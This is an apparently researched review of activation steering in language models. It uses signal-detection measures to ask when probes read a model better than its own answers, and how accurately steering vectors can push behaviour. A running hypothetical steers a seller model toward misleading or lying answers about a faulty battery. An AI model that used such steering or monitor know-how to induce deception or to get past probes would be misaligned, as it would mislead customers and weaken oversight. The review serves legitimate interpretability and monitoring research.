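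In Gemma 2 9B, one of these models, detection was close to zero below a steering strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. This is a psychometric function with steering strength as the stimulus. Detection also depended on the vector's direction. Among vectors of equal length made by other methods, the model reported 64% to 96% of those whose cosine similarity to the type used in training was about 0.7 or more, and 9% or less of those below 0.3. Being able to report steering did not help the models withstand it. In five of them, steering toward a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the fine-tuning.

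The prompt also changes what a model can report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) inserted a concept into a model's stored activations and asked the model whether this had happened. By default, the insertion had almost no effect on the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an insertion, the model answered "yes" in 39.9% of cases with an insertion and 0.8% of cases without one. The formulas above give a d' of about 2.2 and a c of 1.3 for these rates.

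A calculation like this can count a bias toward "yes" as sensitivity. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested a similar ability and at first seemed to find strong detection when researchers added large vectors at early layers. But the vectors had made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, which explained the whole effect. Because this bias occurred only when a vector was present, it raised the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate, as real sensitivity would. Asking unrelated yes-or-no questions can reveal the bias, and *Latent Introspection* included such questions as controls.

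A person reading the text has different information from a probe. A customer who knows nothing about the battery may have a d' near zero for telling the factory-test answer from disclosure, even when a probe separates the two clearly.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared several observers on whether a student or an AI had written each of 300 short German chat messages. Laubrock measured the models' own answers by the difference between the log-probabilities of the words for "AI" and "human".

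| Observer | d' |
|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 1.73 |
| Linear probes on activations (median) | 1.35 |
| People, in a separate experiment (converted from an AUROC of 0.82) | 1.29 |
| Answers of six base models | −0.68 to −0.05 |
| Answers of the same models after post-training | −0.81 to 0.28 |

A negative d' means that the model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Changing the criterion cannot repair this, because the criterion affects every message in the same way. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied judgments of whether an answer was correct. They found that most of the gap between probes and the models' answers came from a misplaced threshold, which they could fix using only the models' output scores. They also found reversed judgments that no such correction could repair. When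 a probe outperforms the model's own answer, the cause may therefore be the criterion, d' or both.

### How training changes what a model reports

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change d' for the model's answers while leaving it nearly unchanged for a probe. Laubrock compared the six base models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions on chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. With identical prompts, post-training lowered d' for the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average across model families. But a probe trained on one version's activations at the tokens of the text itself worked almost equally well on the other version.

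Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", showed the opposite pattern. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but one base model, Apertus 1.5 8B, tended to rank false statements above true ones in its answers (d' = −0.88). After fine-tuning on example dialogues, its answers had a d' of 4.54, the highest value the test could register.

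Laubrock located these changes by copying activations between the two versions of a model. By the middle layers, the difference was in the activations after the text, where the model processes the question and computes its answer. At lower layers, the activations of the text itself sometimes carried part of the change, up to 82% for the negated statements in OLMo 2 7B. Post-training therefore sometimes changes how the model represents the text.

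Fine-tuning can lead a model to misread its own activations on unfamiliar kinds of text. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles with correct labels for human or AI authorship. Compared with training on the conversations alone, this raised d' for the model's answers from −0.06 to 2.18 on newspaper segments but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages. A probe on the same model still separated the chat messages with a d' of 1.32. The features that mark AI authorship in news indicated the wrong author in chats, and the model's answers followed them. A seller model trained to recognize misleading claims about one kind of product could fail in the same way on another, even if its activations contained the necessary information.

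### Does changing the criterion leave d' alone?

Rewarding people more for hits makes them more willing to say "yes", and in the standard theory this moves the criterion without affecting d'. If the same is true of models, d' measures how well they discriminate, regardless of how the question is phrased.

Laubrock tested this by stating in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The criterion (c) moved toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever percentage the prompt stated. Across all 72, the average size of the change was 1.19 for c and 0.14 for d', and the changes in d' had no consistent direction. The fairest test comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough for the criterion to move freely. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in three, with an average change in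 d' of 0.10.

So d' was roughly constant, but it varied enough that a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two prompts should be given little weight. When the stated share goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" should change by 2.77 for every text. The base models' log-odds changed by 6% to 51% of that amount, which resembles the caution people usually show. In five of the six families, the post-trained model's log-odds changed by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

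The comparison with people fails when the observer also produces what it judges. In the signal-detection study, Cacioli varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If temperature worked like a reward for saying "yes", it would move the criterion and leave AUROC unchanged. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the criterion moved, but AUROC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models had not become more accurate. The Llama-3-8B base model's share of correct answers on one question set fell from 59% to 34%. A person in an experiment judges a fixed stimulus, whereas a model at a different temperature may write a different answer and then score that. Steering raises the same problem because it changes the text as well as the activations that a monitor reads.

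*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction to decisions about whether to act. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi often called it when it shouldn't have.

To compare criteria between models, Dong and colleagues built questions with a numerical scale for the evidence. Each describes an object or place in some state, with the goal at 0, and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. The evidence is the amount by which the tool brings the state closer to the goal:

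evidence = |state before| − |state after|

A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, so the evidence is +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes it to −5, so the evidence is −3. In a dangerously wet room, with a state of 3, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The same knowledge about the tools therefore leads to opposite answers. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

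P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(evidence − τ)])

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the evidence at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion.

The researchers tested 44 open models. Among the 21 that answered without extended reasoning and had a well-determined criterion, 18 said "yes" too rarely. Reversing the question so that "No" meant acting showed that in some models this was mostly a preference for the word "No". Unlike in a typical human psychometric function, the share of "yes" answers jumped between evidence of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model was reliably more likely to approve a tool at +3 than at +1, so the models responded to the direction of a tool's effect but hardly to its size.

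Dong and colleagues then steered five models along a direction fitted to each model's own "yes" and "no" answers. On the tool-calling test, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate rose from 37% to 55%, c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. These results are weak evidence that steering preserves sensitivity (d'), because they considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

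Their next experiment is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves and tested them on new questions. The criterion moved toward acting in all four. The slope did not change significantly in any, though the data for two could not rule out a meaningful change. On five outside tests, any change in AUROC was within 0.02. Balanced accuracy rose where a model had started out too cautious, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had started out too ready to act. Training on the correct answers did raise the slope in all four models.

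Steering can therefore make a behavior more common without making the model better at distinguishing when that behavior is appropriate. If steering the vacuum seller toward disclosure only moves its criterion, it will warn more customers about a weak battery, including those who ask about a vacuum whose battery is fine. Researchers can detect these false alarms only if they also test products without the fault.

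## Why a short move could be easier or harder

Two behaviors with a low d' lie close together relative to the spread within each. Steering a model from one to the other could be easier because a weaker push should be enough to change the answer. It could also be harder, because the small difference between the behaviors can make the right direction difficult to find. If another behavior lies beyond the target, the push can more easily overshoot into it.

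### Strength

A nearby target behavior may be easier to steer toward because the push covers less distance and so should do less damage to the rest of the model's behavior.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it applies to the size of the shift, which is the steering strength multiplied by the length of the steering vector. A vector made by subtracting one average from another is as long as the distance between them, so a strength of 1 covers the whole distance, however long it is. In the earlier invented example, a strength of 1 shifts an honest activation by 5 toward misleading answers and by 13 toward lies.

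For the second premise there is a theoretical argument. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, score a model from −1, if it never shows the target behavior, to 1, if it always does. Under their assumptions, steering guarantees a score of at least

tanh(k × shift + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the score without steering and k is a constant that depends on the model and the vector. Unless B₀ is close to −1, this guarantee rises almost in a straight line at first and levels off near 1.

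The damage starts more slowly. Wolf and colleagues assume that on an unrelated question, steering changes the raw scores of the likely answers at random. Raising a wrong answer's raw score by x multiplies its weight by eˣ, and lowering it by x multiplies its weight by e⁻ˣ. The average of these factors is about 1 + x²/2, so the wrong answers gain weight overall, in proportion to the square of the shift. A shift a quarter as long would do about a sixteenth of the damage. When Wolf and colleagues steered models toward or away from harmful and racist answers, performance on knowledge questions and coding fell in roughly this way.

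A short move loses part of its advantage if its side effects aren't random. For example, if steering toward misleading answers consistently makes the model more flattering, the flattery can grow in direct proportion to the shift.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, provide broader evidence that stronger steering makes answers worse. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength rose, while expression of the target trait first rose and then fell. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers produced by prompting. The vectors for different behaviors can differ in length, so the same strength can shift the model by different amounts. The results therefore support a link between strength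 and answer quality within each behavior, but they don't show that steering toward a nearby behavior harms answers less than steering toward a distant one.

A short distance between averages also doesn't guarantee that a small push will change the answer. Suppose a model shows the target behavior in 25% of its answers, so B₀ is −0.5. Wolf and colleagues' formula then requires k × shift to reach 0.55 to guarantee an even split. If the model shows the behavior in only 0.5% of answers, B₀ is −0.99 and k × shift has to reach 2.65, nearly five times as much. A vacuum seller that almost never misleads customers might therefore need a large shift even if its misleading answers lie close to its honest ones.

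### Direction

Researchers estimate the average activation for each behavior from examples, so the estimates contain some error. When the true difference between two averages is small, this error makes up a larger share of the steering vector.

The size of this effect depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define it as

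SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 0)

The total variance of a class is the sum of the variances of its activations in each dimension. This SNR squares the distance and counts the variance in every dimension, including those a good detector would ignore, so it differs from the SNR that Fonseca Rivera and Africa derived for the best linear detector.

Suppose researchers have n independent examples of each behavior. The average of n examples misses the true average by a random error, whose expected squared length is the total variance divided by n. The estimated steering vector is therefore the true difference, d, plus an error, e, that combines the errors in both averages:

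expected ‖e‖² = (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 0) / n = ‖d‖² / (n · SNR)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to any given direction. The true difference and the error then form the two short sides of a right triangle, with the estimated vector as the long side. The expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true vectors is

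cosine ≈ ‖d‖ / √(‖d‖² + ‖e‖²) ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n · SNR))

*Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (Jung, 2016) proves the same limit for a family of directions that has the difference in averages as a limiting case. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed examples, very many dimensions, and variance that is not concentrated in a few of them. Real activations often violate the last condition, which makes the cosine less predictable from sample to sample.

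The following values are an illustration, calculated from the formula for two behaviors whose spread stays the same as they move closer together.

| Distance between averages | SNR | Examples per class | Expected cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Half | 0.025 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Quarter | 0.00625 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Quarter | 0.00625 | 1,600 | 0.95 |

A quarter of the distance means a sixteenth of the SNR, so restoring the original accuracy takes 16 times as many examples.

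Bhattarai and Alhanai tested how closely SNR tracks the accuracy of the estimated direction, using synthetic activations for which they knew the true direction. Each activation combined one target feature with 20 to 120 active distractors, and they built every vector from 400 pairs. Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between SNR and accuracy was 0.91. SNR was only weakly related to the number of active distractors (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped.

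With a cosine of 0.62, the estimated vector in this calculation still contains the full true difference, so steering at a strength of 1 still moves the model all the way to the target on average. But it also moves the model 1.26 times as far in directions unrelated to the target. This error depends on what varied among the examples. In the vacuum case, it might include a chance difference in topic or tone between the sampled honest and misleading answers.

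The error is as long for the near pair as for the distant pair, because it depends only on the spread and the number of examples. If the distance between the distant averages is 1, the error is 0.32 long in both cases. The whole push is 1.05 long for the distant target and 0.40 for the near one, so at a strength of 1 the short move disturbs the model less in total. This advantage shrinks if the near target needs a strength well above 1, because the strength multiplies the error too. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as Wolf and colleagues do, creates a different problem, because only 62% of the length of the near target's vector then points the right way.

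The same reasoning explains why Bas and Novak found that, for a "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples steered better even though the measured difference between positive and negative activations shrank. Random error lengthens an estimated vector, so its length can be misleading when the sample is small. With 100 examples per class, the near vector in the illustration would be 1.6 times as long as the true difference, and more examples would bring it closer to the true length.

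A poorly estimated direction may still work well as a detector. Jung proves that, under the same conditions, classification can become almost perfect even though the estimated direction stays at a fixed angle from the true one. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers that vary independently and by the same amount. At an SNR of 0.00625, the d' along the true direction would be 7.2. Along an estimated direction with a cosine of 0.62, it would be 4.4, which gives an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations are much less favorable because their numbers vary together. Still, the calculation gives another reason why a good detector may steer poorly.

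### What matched pairs change

The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but contrastive activation addition uses matched pairs, so whatever the two members of a pair share adds no error. If r is the correlation between their activations, averaged over dimensions in proportion to variance, the formula becomes

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (1 − r)/(n · SNR))

With r = 0.9, the near pair of behaviors in the illustration would reach a cosine of 0.93 instead of 0.62 from 100 pairs of examples. Reaching 0.95 would take 160 pairs instead of 1,600 examples per class.

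Matching may help most when the behaviors are similar. A misleading answer can share most of its content with an honest one, so r could rise as the behaviors get closer. If the spread of the differences within pairs shrank in proportion to their average, the direction would be no harder to estimate for closer behaviors.

The difficulty returns if the differences vary from pair to pair. A denial takes much the same form for a vacuum, a car or an insurance policy, but a misleading answer might use an irrelevant test for one product, a selective statistic for another and a vague comparison for a third. Although these answers have the same purpose, they could change the activations in different directions, and subtraction within pairs wouldn't remove that variation.

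Labels are another possible source of error, because people may disagree more often about which answers are misleading than about which are false. If 15% of the pairs are labeled backwards, the average difference shrinks by 30%, and researchers need at least twice as many pairs to estimate its direction as accurately as with correct labels.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly vectors from matched pairs stabilize as pairs are added. For each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2, Braun drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared their vectors with one built from 500 pairs. For most behaviors, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, although the speed varied noticeably between behaviors. These values slightly overstate accuracy because the 500 pairs included the subsets. By the reasoning above,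 a similarity of 0.90 at 100 pairs would mean about 0.87 with the true direction.

The datasets mostly contrasted a trait with its opposite, which is more like contrasting disclosure with denial than with the factory-test answer. So they don't show how many pairs a subtle contrast requires.

### Stopping

A distant target at the end of a line is hard to overshoot. But when the target is in the middle, too small a push leaves the model where it was and too large a push takes it past the target.

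As a second illustration, suppose that honest, misleading and lying cases are normally distributed along a line, with means of 0, 1 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 each. The answer is honest if a case falls below 0.5, misleading between 0.5 and 2.5, and a lie above 2.5. These boundaries are halfway between neighboring means. Steering adds the same shift to every honest case.

| Shift | Honest | Misleading | Lying |
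|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 4 | <1% | 7% | 93% |

A shift of 1, which moves the honest average to the misleading average, puts only 62% of cases in the middle zone, and no shift can put more than 68% there. A shift of 4 puts 93% in the last zone, and a shift of 5 would raise this to 99%.

The misses come partly from the spread, which is as large as the distance from honest to misleading. If the standard deviation were 0.25, a shift of 1 would put 98% of cases in the middle zone. The misses also come from shifting every case by the same amount, the limitation that Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose identified. Moving each activation to position 1, instead of moving it by 1, would put every case in the middle zone, provided that position on the line controls the answer.

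Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming zones or a normal distribution. They analyze a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. Steering with a difference in averages then changes each token's probability in a simple way:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(steering strength × M)

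M is the token's log-odds, which measures how much more likely the token is in the positive examples than in the negative ones. As steering strength increases, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average M of all tokens. But tokens with higher M gain probability and raise that average, until it exceeds the M of all but the highest tokens. The probability of most tokens therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in eleven language models.

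We can apply the formula to the vacuum seller by treating each kind of answer as one token. Suppose honest, misleading and lying answers have M values of 0, 1 and 4 and start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. As steering strength rises, the probability of the misleading answer peaks at 15%, when the probability of lying is already 21%. For a second prompt with starting probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, the misleading answer peaks at 60%, and at a lower strength. No single strength is best for both prompts, which is why Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting it to the input.

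The stopping problem arises only if lies are further along the same direction than misleading answers. If researchers build the vector from honest and misleading answers, misleading answers may have the highest M. In that case, increasing the strength would make them more common without producing lies. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the arrows toward misleading and lying answers were 76 degrees apart, so overshooting one target did not mean approaching the other. Researchers would need measurements to find out whether real kinds of dishonesty fall on one line.

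### When the path is curved

Even if behaviors have a natural order, their activations may follow a curve, and pushing in a straight line from one point on the curve to another leaves the curve in between. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined this by asking Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about concepts with a known order (weekdays, months, letters and ages), such as which day comes four days after Monday. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface through the model's normal activations.

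To fit a curve, they recorded the activation at layer 28 just before the answer and used principal component analysis to reduce it from thousands of numbers to 64. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments, through the points and closed it into a loop for weekdays and months.

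They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each point on it was an average set of probabilities, such as a high probability for Friday and small ones for Thursday and Saturday. They could then check whether answers far apart in activation were also far apart in output. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the correlation with distance along the output curve. The last two give the total distance from natural outputs during steering, where lower is better.

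| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line | Curved steering | Straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Distance along the activation curve matched output distance closely in every task, but straight-line distance was a much poorer guide, especially for ages. This weakens the assumption that two behaviors with nearby averages must produce similar outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues found an extreme case in a small video model that tracks a car on a hill. Its activation curve folds back on itself, so positions far apart on the hill can have almost the same activation. Straight-line distance had a correlation of only 0.06 with output distance in that model.

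The researchers steered the model by replacing its activation with each of 50 points along a path between two answers. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight paths, it jumped between answers that were not neighbors, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day, month, letter or age. On average, outputs along straight paths were 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along curved paths.

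The researchers also worked backward from a natural sequence of outputs. They optimized a path of activations to produce that sequence, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent toward the activation curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the match with the curve (R²) was 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

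The two kinds of steering were not perfectly matched. Straight steering replaced the whole activation, whereas curved steering replaced only the part within the 64 dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Keeping the rest might explain some of curved steering's advantage in naturalness. It can't explain the difference in distance correlations, which the researchers measured without steering, and it doesn't apply to the backward search.

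Steering to an intermediate target can also distort a model's predictions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines activations that lead a model to predict numbers from a normal distribution with a given mean and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700 passed through a mean of 500, but the predictions there were spread too widely. Steering along the curve that the activations form preserved the shape of the distribution.

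An average can therefore look right when the individual outputs are wrong. An even mixture of the two end distributions would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be 224. Similarly, a lying vector at half strength might make the vacuum seller disclose the fault to half its customers and deny it to the rest. Its average honesty score would be in the middle, even though it never gave the factory-test answer.

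Curvature makes short moves between true neighbors easier, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If we place the seven weekdays evenly on a circle of radius 1, the straight line between adjacent days strays at most 0.10 from the circle. The line between days three apart strays up to 0.78, most of the way to the center. Steering with a vector built from honest and misleading answers could therefore keep activations close to natural ones in cases where applying a lying vector at partial strength would not.

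This comparison assumes that honesty has a curve like the one for weekdays, which may not be true. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and they fit the curves for letters and ages using their known order. They leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. *Curveball Steering* (2026) comes closer to these behaviors by testing a curved steering method on behavior datasets in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The method worked best where the activations were most curved. One of its measures was a classifier's score on the steered activations, which can rise without the answer changing, but in the Llama model the probability of the target answer followed the same pattern.

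## Whether discriminability predicts steering success

If a small difference between two behaviors makes the direction between them hard to estimate, steering should work worse for behaviors with a low d'. Researchers have checked this by measuring separation and steering success across dozens of behaviors. Two teams found a strong relationship, and a third found none.

### Separation along the steering direction

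Braun measured d' in Llama 2 for the 36 behaviors described earlier. Steering with a difference in averages moves activations along the line through the two averages. Braun projected every activation onto that line, which reduces it to a single number, and compared the numbers for the two kinds of answer:

d' = |mean₁ − mean₀| / √[(variance₁ + variance₀) / 2]

This d' can't exceed that of the best linear probe, because the steering direction ignores the spread within each class.

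Braun then steered the model on 500 new questions per behavior. Behaviors with a higher d' had steeper slopes, larger average effects at a strength of 1, and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. All three rank correlations were statistically significant. For the six most steerable behaviors, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun wrote the paired prompts. For the six least steerable, about half did.

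A second measure, directional agreement, predicted the same outcomes. It is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it is short when they point in many directions and partly cancel. The difference within a pair was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behavior have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector equals the vector's length divided by theirs. Under that assumption, agreement would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

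But high agreement doesn't guarantee good steering. Some of Braun's prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and left out the answer letter. The differences within these pairs agreed so well that, for most behaviors, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. Yet these vectors steered no better than vectors from the other prompts, probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so part of the agreement came from the effect of the instructions. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviors whose vectors come from the same kind of prompt, but increasing it by changing the prompt may not improve steering.

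Braun also measured d' along the directions of two linear classifiers fitted to separate the classes, and concluded that separation predicts steering whichever direction one measures it along. The evidence for this is weaker, because Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations and measured d' on the same ones. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labeled, so good separation was nearly certain even for behaviors that steered badly. For one of the two classifiers, d' did not correlate significantly with d' along the steering line.

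The earlier paper by Braun and colleagues reports the same relationships from the same model and datasets, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Results in six more models

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, seven on safety and five on truthfulness. They built each vector from half of a dataset and measured the slope of the model's response on the other half, at every layer. The table gives the range of correlations with that slope across the six models.

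| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | Squared distance between averages, divided by total variance | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | How closely each pair's difference matches the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the classes | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many independent ways the pairs' differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

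The simplest measures predicted steerability best. SNR also correlated strongly with steerability within the truthfulness datasets alone (0.69 to 0.86). These datasets contrast true and false statements of five kinds, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within a work of fiction.

A correlation across layers and datasets could arise simply because later layers have both higher SNR and stronger steering effects. To rule this out, Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average effect of each layer, which compares behaviors at the same layer, and the correlation was still 0.74. Removing the average effect of each dataset instead, which compares layers for the same behavior, also gave 0.74, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. The number of data points overstates the evidence, though, because neighboring layers of one model give similar results and the truthfulness figures come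 from only five datasets.

SNR may predict steering success because it tracks how well the estimated vector matches the true direction. It did so in the synthetic test described earlier, even when the researchers fixed the number of dimensions, distractors and features and varied only the gap between the classes (median correlation 0.92). This agrees with the estimation formula in the previous section. But the synthetic activations did not feed into a model that produced answers, so the test cannot show that a better estimate leads to better steering.

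### How much of the correlation comes from vector length?

Part of the relationship may be built into the measurements. Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, left each steering vector at its natural length, so a strength of 1 moves the model further when the two averages are further apart.

Suppose two behaviors have the same spread and respond equally to each unit of push, but the averages for one are twice as far apart. That behavior's vector is twice as long, so its slope is twice as steep and its SNR is four times as high. SNR would then predict steerability perfectly, even though neither behavior responds more readily to the same push.

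Two results suggest that length is not the whole explanation. On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that SNR predicted steerability better than the squared distance alone in five of the six models. In Braun's data, d' also predicted the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. As long as the steering is weak, lengthening a vector increases its effect on each input without reversing it, so a vector that moves a third of inputs the wrong way should still do so at twice the length.

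This distinction matters when the steering vector is short. A vector from disclosure to the misleading factory-test answer might have a shallow slope only because it is short, in which case a higher strength would fix the problem. But if the vector moved the answers to many customers toward disclosure, a higher strength would make those errors worse.

### A study that found no relationship

Bas and Novak compared separation with steering success for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits and imitations of famous people. The correlation was −0.045. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of behaviors, is about −0.32 to 0.24, so a true correlation of 0.7 would be unlikely to produce this result by chance.

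Unlike the other teams, they measured separation as a raw difference, without dividing by the spread within each class, so the same distance can correspond to very different values of d'. It is also unclear what they took the difference between. They describe it in one passage as the average difference between positive and negative activations, and in another as the difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples. The second would measure how different the texts are, from which we can infer little about the activations.

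Bas and Novak also measured success differently from the other teams. They had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each free-text answer expressed the trait, whereas the other teams measured changes in the model's raw scores for two fixed options. Those raw scores can shift without changing which option the model would choose, while a free-text answer has to express the trait and stay readable over many tokens. Bas and Novak also correlated separation with the trait score after steering, not with the increase over the unsteered model, so a trait the model already showed strongly would count as a success even if steering added nothing.

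Another problem is that, for most behaviors, trait expression peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, although some formatting habits kept benefiting from stronger steering. Suppose that every trait peaks when the activation has moved by 4. A vector of length 1 reaches the peak at a strength of 4, and a vector of length 2 reaches it at a strength of 2. At a strength of 1 the longer vector scores higher, but at a strength of 4 it has overshot and the shorter one scores higher. A comparison that uses the same strengths for every behavior could therefore show no overall correlation even if separation matters. Bas and Novak don't specify which strengths their success scores cover.

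Their results by category are also hard to reconcile. They say personality traits peak lower than personas such as pirates or vegans, but report an average score of 90.8 for steered personality traits and 67.1 for steered personas.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, confirmed the rise and fall on a much larger scale. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and many strengths. A language model labeled each of 1.4 million answers as a success, as missing the concept, or as failing to answer the prompt coherently. As strength increased, fewer answers missed the concept but more were incoherent, so success peaked at intermediate strengths. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

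Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict these three outcomes by comparing the model's activations with and without steering over the first few tokens of an answer. It worked moderately well on concepts left out of its training, with an average F1 score of about 0.72 for vectors made from differences in averages. (F1 is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both misses and false alarms.) The classifier relied more on whether the activations had moved in the direction of the steering vector than on how far they had moved. This doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests another reason why the raw distance between averages could be a poor predictor.

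The null result is therefore good evidence against using vector length to choose which behaviors to steer. It provides little evidence about d', which Bas and Novak did not measure.

### Decodable but not steerable

A high d' may not be enough for steering to work, because a model can contain information that has no direct effect on what it writes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) distinguishes decodability from steerability. A concept is decodable at a layer if a probe can read it from the activations, and steerable there if adding a vector changes the output as intended.

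Billa used prompts with a single correct next token, such as "2 + 5 =" or "Paris is the capital of". To make a steering vector for one answer, such as "9", Billa took the average activation for prompts with that answer and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. Billa then tested whether adding the vector to the other prompts raised the probability of "9".

In Gemma 2-2B, a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to an earlier layer's activations, predicted steering success better. Billa measured how often it ranked the correct token first. For arithmetic, it never did so at layer 18, although a small neural network trained on the same activations could recover the answer 88% of the time. At layer 23, where steering worked best, the logit lens ranked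 the correct token first 69% of the time.

Logit-lens accuracy also predicted which concepts steering would affect. For each of 24 concepts with two possible answers, Billa compared the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer with the largest effect of steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. The continent of a place was among the concepts with higher accuracy, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. Some concepts involving odd and even numbers had an accuracy below 5%, and steering them typically changed the target's probability by less than one percentage point.

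Part of this correlation comes from concepts with zero accuracy, which also had almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others, including the two largest.

Billa's explanation is that the final step is roughly linear, so that

scores(activation + vector) ≈ scores(activation) + scores(vector)

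Steering then works if the vector, passed through the final step on its own, gives the target token a high score. A concept about odd and even numbers was one exception to the overall pattern. Its logit-lens accuracy was 27%, but steering toward "odd" failed because the vector ranked "odd" 13,440th among all tokens. Steering toward "she" failed even though the vector favored that word. The word's probability was already about 0.4, and steering added only about one percentage point.

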